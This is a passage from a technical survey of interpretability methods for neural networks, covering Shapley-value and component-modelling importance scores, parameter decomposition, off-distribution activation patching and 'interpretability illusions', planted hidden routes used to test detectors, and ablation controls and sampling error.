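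Held and Yang's version of the early stop makes their scores less useful for finding redundancy. They stopped each shuffle when fewer than half of the heads remained, to focus on the nearly intact network. Suppose the network gives some answer as long as any one of ten heads remains. By symmetry and efficiency, each of the ten should score 1/10. But the answer changes only when the last of them is removed, and the chance of this happening while at least half of the 144 heads remain is less than 1 in 1,000, so their procedure would give all ten scores close to zero.

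When there are only a few components, a researcher can run every combination instead of sampling. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides one attention head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. Each input takes its activation from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, so there are only eight combinations.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SHAP values, an approximation to Shapley values, to choose which attention heads to zero in tasks such as closing brackets in code. Few heads had substantial scores, so the experiments often zeroed fewer heads than the limit allowed.

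### Predicting the effect of an ablation

In *component modelling*, the aim is to predict what a model will output after any given set of ablations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use a linear predictor, which gives each component a fixed score and adds up the scores of the components that remain. They fit it separately for each input:

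1. Choose an input, such as one photograph.
2. Set the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero. Record the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
3. Repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times with different random sets.
4. Use linear regression to predict the recorded values from which components were kept. Each component's coefficient is its score.

Shah and colleagues then tested the predictor on new random sets. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions from single ablations. For a vision transformer with 82,944 components, the correlations were 0.76 for the predictor and 0.65 for single ablations.

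A correlation of 0.65 means a linear predictor accounts for only about 42% of the variation between ablations. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that components interact in ways a sum can't represent. The scores were still good enough to guide edits. Ablating eight filters reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without lowering its overall accuracy.

When effects don't add, the coefficients depend on how many components the experimenter ablates. Suppose the experimenter ablates each component independently with probability α. After enough runs, A's coefficient is the average output with A kept minus the average output with A ablated. B is intact in a share 1 − α of the runs, so for two components

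coefficient of A = (1 − α) × removal effect + α × restoration effect

If each component is ablated independently with probability α = 5%, an input to an OR gate gets a score of 0.05, an input to an AND gate gets 0.95, and an input to an adder gets 0.5. Shah and colleagues instead ablated a fixed number of components, but this makes little difference when there are thousands of components.

Unlike the Shapley value, the coefficient differs between the gates, but only because it is close to the single-ablation score, so it still underestimates redundant components. If any one of three components is enough, each has a coefficient of α², or 0.0025.

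With two components, the coefficient at α = ½ equals the Shapley value. The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that, for any number of components, averaging the coefficient over all values of α from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. Single ablation, component modelling and the Shapley value therefore all average the effect of removing a component, but they use different weights for how much of the rest of the network is already missing.

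### Causal importance in parameter decomposition

These methods score components that the researcher has already chosen, whereas parameter decomposition looks for the components and their importance together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, or parts, and defines a part's *causal importance* on an input by how far an experimenter can ablate it without changing the output.

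A second neural network learns to predict each part's importance g, from 0 to 1. The experimenter may then multiply each part by any number between g and 1, so a part with importance 0 can be weakened or removed, but one with importance 1 has to stay as it is. The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of multipliers, so any set of parts that includes all the important ones has to reproduce it. Training also pushes the importance values down so that as few parts as possible count as important.

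This condition treats the four pairs differently:

- *AND gate and adder.* Both components are important, because losing either one changes the output.
- *Cancelling pair.* Both are important, because the output changes if only one is present.
- *OR gate.* Only one has to be important. If A always stays, the output is right whatever happens to B, and the reverse is also true.

Since training favours fewer important parts, it should mark only one input to the OR gate as important, and the condition doesn't determine which one. In the earlier example of 100 identical neurons that must average more than 0.5, it would mark 51 as important and 49 as unimportant. An importance of zero therefore doesn't mean that a part did nothing.

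No one can test every combination, so the 2025 method tried random ones, which can miss redundancy. Suppose the output equals the strength of the strongest of ten interchangeable parts, and training wrongly marks all ten as unimportant. If the method sets each strength at random between 0 and 1, the strongest will average about 0.91, so the output barely changes from its original value of 1. An adversary would reveal the mistake by setting all ten to zero, which reduces the output to zero.

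Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the permitted combination that does the most damage. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 parts in use had an importance above zero at any one token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.84 with random permitted ablations and 2.94 with only the parts whose importance was above zero. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation, so this increase is substantial.

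The decomposition also failed against an adversary. After 20 steps of search, its predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but argue against requiring complete robustness, because an adversary can combine tiny, accidental effects that would never matter in practice. They don't yet know how much is enough.

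Testing more than one combination of parts rules out decompositions that reproduce the model's outputs without explaining the model. For example, a decomposition could have a separate part for every training text, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. It would get perfect results if each text were tested with only its own part present. Under the stricter condition, the combinations tested can include parts for other texts, which would disrupt the output.

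### Fair shares and causes

Shapley's axioms describe a fair division of a payoff. They don't obviously describe causation, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the two as the same and call the properties "axioms of faithful interpretation". Causes don't have to share credit. When both inputs to an AND gate are 1, changing either one to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so each could be given a score of 1. Only the efficiency axiom forces their scores to add up to 1.

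Efficiency also makes a component's score depend on how the researcher divides up the rest of the network. Suppose B in the AND gate is two neurons that must both be on. If the researcher scores them separately, A's Shapley value falls from ½ to ⅓, but its degree of responsibility stays at 1 because removing A still switches the output off.

Symmetry causes a more serious problem with preemption. In the earlier network with a suppressed backup, A produces the output, and R would supply the backup if A were absent. V is 1 whenever A or R is present, so the two are interchangeable and each gets ½, even though only A is an actual cause under Halpern's definition. Treating the backup's output as a third component helps only partly, because A then gets ⅔ but R and the backup still get ⅙ each, although the backup was inactive in the original run.

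Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores summarise many interventions and don't have to define causation. Each term in the formula compares two runs that an experimenter can carry out, so a Shapley value is a component's average causal effect over different states of the rest of the network, just as an ordinary importance score can be an average over prompts. A nonzero score means that the component made a difference in at least one of those states.

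This reply is sound, but it removes the main argument for the Shapley value over other averages. If the score is just a summary, its weights should suit the question, and fairness is no longer a reason to weight sets of every size equally. An engineer who plans to delete 5% of a model's filters learns more from ablating about 5% of them at a time. A researcher who wants to know what produced a particular answer needs the runs that hold the backup at its actual value, and an average over all combinations mixes those runs with many others.

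## Checking whether the intervention created the effect

A Shapley value averages over many runs with different components missing, and most of those runs put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. A single patch can also produce such a state, which is called *off-distribution*. The network still computes an output from it, but may do so by a route it never uses otherwise. In an earlier example, setting a component to 60 instead of its usual 3 or 5 activated a spare copy of its signal, so the output was right for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works.

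Spoofing, where a replacement value inserts misleading information, usually inflates a component's importance by making the answer worse. An off-distribution patch can also mislead by producing the answer the researcher predicted. Suppose a researcher patches one direction, the model's next word changes from "she" to "he", and the researcher concludes that the model normally stores gender along that direction. That conclusion doesn't follow if the patch produced "he" through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

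### Mixing two ordinary states

Patching part of an activation combines some coordinates of one ordinary state with the remaining coordinates of another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a circle to show why the result may not be ordinary. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its states on some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0). The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

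√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% further out than any ordinary state. Grant and colleagues also prove that the only convex shapes that contain every such mixture are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In a box, each neuron can take any value in its range, regardless of the other neurons' values. Neurons in a trained network usually depend on one another, so their states are unlikely to fill a box.

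The proof shows that some patches push activations outside the ordinary region, but not how many do or how far. Grant and colleagues therefore measured the effect of three common methods on activations in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. With each method, the altered activations were further from ordinary ones than two samples of ordinary activations were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

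Experimenters can avoid part of the change when they edit activations through a sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) recommends keeping the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The experimenter adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation. This separates the effect of the edit from the effect of a poor reconstruction, although the edited activation may still be off-distribution.

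### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A state that no prompt has produced is harmless if later computation does not depend on what is new about it. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons. Raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 may create such a state, but the next layer receives the same sum. More generally, adding a vector v to an activation h does not change the output of a weight matrix W if Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. The set of all such v is the *null space* of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation, such as one that uses only the sign of a coordinate.

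They call a divergence *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. In their example, a layer has three neurons:

n₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if n₁ + n₂ + n₃ is above zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two ordinary states. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The experimenter adds this difference to each B state to turn it into an A.

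| State (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

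In the first patched state, the entire total comes from n₃, which is zero in every ordinary state. The experiment still seems to have worked perfectly, because both patched states count as class A.

A hidden pathway can also change the network's output in contexts the experimenter didn't test. Grant and colleagues add a later layer with a third class, C. The scores are n₁ + n₂ + 0.5n₃ for A, 0.25 for B, and n₃ + v − 1 for C, where v comes from elsewhere in the context. Without the patch, n₃ is 0, so C can't win unless v is above 1.25. In the first patched case, n₃ is 0.5, so C wins whenever v is above 0.75. An experimenter who tests the patch only with v = 0 gets A, as expected, because A and B tie and the network picks the first. With v = 1, the same patch gives C. No one can test every context, so Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their interventions move the activations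 and to test the interventions in several contexts.

They also tried to prevent the problem by adding a term to the training objective of distributed alignment search. The term pulls each patched activation towards the average of ordinary activations that have the intended values. In a language model, giving this term a small weight alongside the usual objective moved the patched activations closer to ordinary ones without reducing accuracy. On an artificial task, training on a version of the term alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual training, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. But a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones.

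### A patch that works through an inactive coordinate

Two years earlier, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described a particularly deceptive case. As in the earlier example of gender and verb number, the patched direction combines two signals: one that differs between the prompts but is unused, and one that can affect the output. Here, though, the second signal is inactive on ordinary inputs.

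Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first coordinate tracks the input, but nothing uses it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. The third carries x to the output. Let d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction of length 1 that combines the first two coordinates. Patching along d from x = −1 into x = +1 goes as follows:

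1. The original state is (1, 0, 1), and its position along d is 1/√2. The other state is (−1, 0, −1), and its position is −1/√2.
2. The experimenter moves the original state along d by the difference, −√2. This adds (−1, −1, 0).
3. The new state is (0, −1, 1), so the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

The output is now what the network gives for x = −1, so d appears to carry the input. However, the change came entirely from h₂, which is 0 on every ordinary input, while h₃ is still 1. Patching h₁ alone does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching h₂ alone does nothing because it is 0 in both states.

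A removal test gives the same misleading result. Projecting d out of (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0. The direction therefore appears both necessary and sufficient.

Two other checks reveal the problem. If the experimenter holds h₂ at its usual value of 0 during the patch, the state is (0, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. If the experimenter patches h₁ and h₂ in full, the state is (−1, 0, 1) and the output again stays at 1. Patching a direction within this pair therefore changes the output, even though patching the whole pair does not.

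Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, −1) and an output of −1. This state is also off-distribution, since h₁ and h₃ are always equal on ordinary inputs, but the mismatch is harmless because nothing uses h₁. Whether the patch along d is harmful depends on the claim. Its output matches that of an ordinary state, so it causes no problem for a claim about the final sum as a whole, but it misleads a researcher who wants to know which coordinate supplied the signal. Grant and colleagues point out that a divergence can similarly be harmless to a claim about a whole matrix multiplication but harmful to one about its separate terms.

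### The same pattern in GPT-2

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space therefore have no effect on its output, so the activations could contain many signals that the model doesn't use.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the layer 8 MLP on the IOI task. This MLP sits between the heads that signal the repeated name's position and the name mover heads that use this signal, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this signal in the MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the logit difference fell. When it fell by more than 100%, the wrong name usually had the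 higher logit.

| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation uses | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP results resemble the toy network's, because most of the effect disappears without the unused part of the direction, and patching the whole activation slightly increases the right name's lead. For the residual stream, the middle row keeps the part of the direction that the name mover heads can use to decide where to attend, and the results are similar in all three rows. Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions in the residual stream because everything written at that position passes through it, so no signal from an earlier layer can bypass the patch.

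Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the directions were tested on sentences with new names, objects and templates. Replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which cannot have learned anything about name order, still left a direction with a stronger effect.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL's knowledge of facts. Patching along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the unused part of the direction. They also showed that editing a fact by making a simple change to one MLP's output weights, a common method, is roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

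### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Most of them had helped develop distributed alignment search, and they see these results as discoveries about how networks distribute information.

Wu and colleagues first criticise the test that separates a direction into used and unused parts. In the toy network, both sides agree that h₃ carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that patching with the second part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject h₃'s direction.

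This calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses one of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the rescaled direction gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. However, d also passes the rescaled test. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the used part of d points the same way as the used part of h₃'s direction. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the used part of an MLP's activation space can have up to 768 dimensions, so different directions can have different used parts.

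Their more important argument is about the choice of axes. We can describe the same hidden state with the coordinates

a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2,  b = (h₂ − h₁)/√2,  c = h₃

On ordinary inputs a is x/√2, b is −x/√2 and c is x. The output is √2a + √2b + c, which equals x − x + x. Every coordinate is now active. The coordinate a, which is the position along d, contributes x on every input, and b cancels it. The two descriptions give the same output for every possible state, so no experiment on the toy network can determine whether patching along d activated an inactive coordinate or disrupted the cancellation between two active ones.

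Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but not for GPT-2. For d alone to carry the signal, we would also have to mix in h₃. In a language model, this would mean mixing the MLP's activations with signals that bypass it, and the model's architecture keeps these separate. Without that mixing, the MLP must contain two copies of the signal that cancel exactly. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that most MLPs between communicating components would contain such pairs.

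We can judge the researcher's usual claim, that the MLP supplies the signal, without settling this. On either description, the first two coordinates together contribute nothing to the output on ordinary inputs, so the claim is false if those coordinates represent the MLP.

Wu and colleagues argue more convincingly against the experimental evidence. Patching the MLP direction changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. They count 4% as finding nothing, and their own search gave similar results (4% and 70%). Makelov and colleagues reply that removing nearly half of the logit difference is a large effect for one component, since several components usually contribute to an answer. Their reply is reasonable, but a researcher who followed the usual standard would not have reported the MLP direction as a success.

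Wu and colleagues object that, for factual recall, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer. These criticisms weaken the evidence that careful researchers would be fooled in practice, but a misleading patch is still possible.

### Planting hidden routes in language models

It is hard to know how often successful patches work through the wrong route, because nobody knows all the right routes in a real language model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint from September, therefore added wrong routes of their own. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. One was choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Their procedure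 was:

1. Choose a direction in the input to a later MLP, and find its highest value on any of the benchmark prompts.
2. Add a unit that activates only above that value and then changes the output, often by pushing towards one of the two answers. The unit is inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers stay the same.
3. Patch an earlier layer and record whether the answer changes as predicted.
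4. Repeat the patched run with the added units switched off. If the predicted answer disappears, the patch succeeded through a planted route.

The study planted 24 units at a time and ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. In three of the four kinds of route, individual units leave their normal range. One kind uses new units, another drives a single existing neuron unusually hard, and the third does the same to 64 existing neurons. The fourth spreads the signal over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

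Liu and Chen then tested ways to detect successes that relied on a planted route. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random wrong-route success higher than a random genuine one. A detector that guesses at random would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Liu and Chen tested the obvious detector, which is how far the patched activation lies from ordinary ones. They measured the distance to the nearest ordinary activation and to a flat surface fitted through nearby ordinary activations (local PCA). On the pronoun task, these distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and routes, which is worse than guessing. They never scored above 0.62 on either task. The wrong-route successes on the pronoun task were usually closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted route can change the answer after a small push, while the model's own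 mechanism often needs a larger one. The result depends partly on how strong they made the planted units, but it shows that keeping a patched activation close to ordinary ones is not enough to ensure that the patch works through the model's own mechanism.

In their own test, Liu and Chen rerun the patched model while keeping every later MLP neuron they analyse within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of that answer's lead disappears. This is like holding h₂ at 0 in the toy network. When the planted route pushed single units outside their normal range, the test's average AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00. These averages somewhat overstate the test's performance, since pooling the GPT-2 pronoun results across configurations lowers the scores to between 0.68 and 0.77. Liu and Chen also describe these cases as a sanity check, because they planted exactly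 the kind of activity the test is designed to detect.

The test was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, and 0.94 for verbs but only 0.54 for pronouns on GPT-2. Moving the later activations closer to combinations seen on ordinary prompts before applying the limits raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verbs. Even then, the test scored only 0.48 on Qwen's pronouns and 0.57 on GPT-2's.

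The toy network's second set of axes shows why such routes are hard to detect. Patching from x = −1 into x = +1 changes (a, b, c) from (1/√2, −1/√2, 1) to (−1/√2, −1/√2, 1). Each coordinate still has a value it takes on an ordinary input, so a test that checks one coordinate at a time detects nothing unusual. Only the combination is new, because a and b always have opposite signs on ordinary inputs.

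Searching for a direction makes wrong-route successes more likely, because the search favours whichever route produces the desired answer most easily. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the three more visible kinds of route, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task got most of their lead from the planted units. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. When they penalised unusual activations after the patched layer in GPT-2, the share on the pronoun task fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

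### How common are hidden routes in unmodified models?

Liu and Chen also applied their test to the original models and added the IOI task for all except Pythia-1.4B. They flagged a success as suspect if limiting the later neurons removed more than the answer's typical lead on ordinary prompts. With standard patching and search methods, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models were suspect, and none were in Qwen.

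The exception was a restricted search in Qwen on the verb and pronoun tasks. Liu and Chen barred the search from using the direction an ordinary search had found and either the one or the four directions in which ordinary activations vary most. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes and 47 of 155 were suspect, or about 30%. On the pronoun task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 were suspect, or 12–14%. By contrast, the same search in Pythia-6.9B with one main direction excluded succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of those successes was suspect. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because nobody knows the correct route and later layers may have compensated for the limits on the neurons.

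The low figures for standard methods are evidence against only some kinds of wrong route. In the models with planted routes, the same cutoff flagged 80–94% of wrong-route successes when single units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unusual. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss routes through attention heads or other positions.

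### Which inference fails

An off-distribution intervention can still establish a causal claim. Woodward requires an intervention to be possible, but he doesn't require the resulting state to be common. In the toy network, moving the state (1, 0, 1) along d from 1/√2 to −1/√2, with everything at right angles to d held fixed, changes the output from 1 to −1, which anyone can check by rerunning the network. An engineer who only wants to control the output could use this fact, and Liu and Chen accept that unusual later computation may not matter for claims about control.

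A researcher goes wrong by inferring the second of these claims from the first:

- If someone set this component to v, the network would output y.
- When the network outputs y on an ordinary prompt, it does so because this component has the value v.

The first claim is about a network with one of its equations replaced, and the second is about the network as it normally runs. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that a controlled effect supports a claim about the manipulation, but that explaining the unmodified computation requires further evidence.

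The missing premise is that the same later computation turns both the patched value and the component's ordinary values into y. This is false in the toy network. After the patch, the output is −1 because h₂ contributes −2. On the ordinary input x = −1, h₂ contributes 0, and the output is −1 because h₃ is −1.

Repeating the patch on more prompts doesn't establish the premise, because every repetition can use the same abnormal route. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its effect with new names and sentence templates. An off-distribution state doesn't show that the conclusion is false either, because patching h₃ also produces such a state, and h₃ does carry the signal.

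Definitions of an actual cause can lead to the same mistake. On the input x = 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. If h₂ had been −1, the output would have been −1. So h₂ = 0 passes the but-for test, and Halpern's definition counts it as a cause of the output if we allow h₂ to be −1. This is like blaming the Queen for the dead plants because they would have lived if she had watered them. Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are, which would give this cause little weight because no ordinary input sets h₂ to −1.

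Defining what is normal is easier here than it was when choosing a baseline for an attention head, because we can record the states that occur on a given set of prompts. But which states count as normal still depends on the prompts. Liu and Chen's planted units are guaranteed to be inactive only on their benchmark sentences about verbs and pronouns. If one of those units also activated on legal contracts, it would be a hidden route for the benchmark and part of the model's ordinary computation for contracts.

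## Judging what a measured importance supports

Even a patch that works through the network's ordinary route may not support a researcher's claim. Ablating a head can lower accuracy because the head does something specific to the task, because it does something every task needs, or because any disturbance at that point in the network would do similar damage. The importance score can be the same in all three cases, so the researcher needs other measurements to compare it with.

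### Random components of the same number and type

The simplest control is to ablate a random set of components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, each random set has the same number of each type of component as the circuit. Matching by type matters because MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. A random set chosen without regard to type would be almost all attention heads, so the comparison would mostly show the difference between ablating MLPs and ablating heads.

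The study covered five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. It selected the top-scoring 10% of components on each of 1,000 prompts, and defined a task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of the prompts. On five of the six tasks, zeroing the circuit lowered accuracy clearly more than zeroing its random match did.

As a second control, the study zeroed the circuits of the other five tasks and measured the damage to the first. A task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than the others did on average, or 5.4 points more when a different method selected the components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The random control had ruled out the possibility that removing any similar set would do as much damage, but not that these components could support many tasks.

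Circuits made of single MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points for the two methods, but much less consistent. A task's circuit typically contained about 4% of the neurons selected on any one prompt, compared with 78–89% for components.

### Changes of the same size

A control can also change the network's activations by the same amount as the ablation. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating a running state. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a vector to the residual stream. For the control, they added the same vector with its entries shuffled, so (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 5 and enter at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer relates to what the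 block computed.

The test covered every block on 50,000 images, with ten shuffles each. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change did almost the same damage. The 90% interval for the average difference between the two ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points. In two classifiers that use only attention, some real ablations did more damage than the shuffled changes, by up to 4.2 points in one and 1.0 in the other.

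The difference in MambaVision was small partly because the total damage was small. The share of the damage specific to the block's content was 0.20, close to the 0.24 in one of the attention-only classifiers but far below the 0.91 in the other.

Ablating several blocks together also revealed effects that ablating them singly had not. Ablating all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 points for shuffled changes to the same blocks.

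The control can itself cause unusual damage, because shuffling can put large values where small ones normally are. In the first layer of one attention-only classifier, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control, which flips the signs of some entries without changing their sizes or positions. This second control gave similar results in MambaVision.

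### When random heads matter more

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) found that random attention heads in Geneformer, a model of gene activity, mattered more than the heads whose attention patterns best matched known regulatory relationships between genes. He ranked the model's 324 heads by this match, then zeroed the top ones and measured how well the model predicted which genes change when an experimenter suppresses another gene.

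The intact model had an AUROC of 0.704. Zeroing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 "regulatory" heads left it between 0.701 and 0.704, with no statistically significant drop. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it slightly but significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the ranking does not identify causally important heads and that the relevant computation is spread redundantly across the network.

A simpler explanation may be that the experiment measured its output at a layer before some of the ablated heads. The intact score of 0.704 is also the score he reports for predictions made from the attention patterns of layer 13, out of 18 layers. If the ablation experiment used those patterns, changing a later layer could not have affected the result, which would explain why zeroing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged. The match with known regulation is strongest in the late layers,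 whereas most of 20 random heads would come from earlier ones. A random control should therefore match the heads' layers as well as their number, and the experimenter should check that the measured output is downstream of the intervention.

### Sampling error

An average score also depends on which prompts the experimenter happened to sample. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a standard bound. After n independent tests, the true average is within

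√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.030.

The bound holds only if the experimenter chooses n in advance. Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when the answer looks clear, which makes them more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for a finding. Asiaee proposes *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. The simplest kind has a margin of 0.070 after 2,000 tests. A kind that adapts to how much the scores vary had a margin of about 0.005 on his IOI circuits.

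Testing many components causes a similar problem. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about seven of them. One correction is to divide δ by 144, which widens the fixed margin of 0.030 to 0.047.

These methods make an estimate more reliable, but the researcher still has to choose what to estimate. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a small image classifier and swapped some of its hidden values with those from other images. The compressed version agreed with the original 98% of the time when he swapped each value with probability 0.1, but only 56% of the time when he swapped each with probability 0.5. He also tested five IOI circuits with 3 to 13 heads, and all passed a recovery threshold of 0.90. He says his method addresses estimation, not whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

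### When the better circuit scores worse

If several circuits pass, the natural choice is the one with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this works. They measured a circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for one task, the correct answer. Faithfulness *misranks* two circuits of equal size when the one with higher faithfulness does worse on the separate prompts.

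They ran four automated search methods on four tasks, including IOI, and compared circuits found by the same method. With activations resampled from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. These errors were usually small, with the higher-ranked circuit doing only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse on average. With zero ablation, faithfulness misranked 42.9% of the pairs from one method, and the higher-ranked circuit in those pairs did 11.75 points worse on average.

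The 11.75 figure applies only to misranked pairs in that one setting. Geng and colleagues used resampling for every final check, so this result partly reflects the difference between zeroing and resampling.

Even with the same replacement values, the two measures can rank circuits differently. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% nearly matches the model's probabilities but gets the answer wrong. Another that gives them 90% and 10% gets the answer right, but its probabilities are far from the model's. Which circuit is better depends on whether the researcher wants to explain which name the model ranks first or how probable it makes each name.

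Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*, in which components inside the circuit receive unusual inputs from the ablated components outside it. In 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 restorations per pair. We would also need to know how often restoration reverses a correct ranking to judge whether it makes faithfulness more reliable.

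### Different circuits that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every candidate explanation in toy models and found that several circuits, and several interpretations of them, could meet the field's usual criteria at once.

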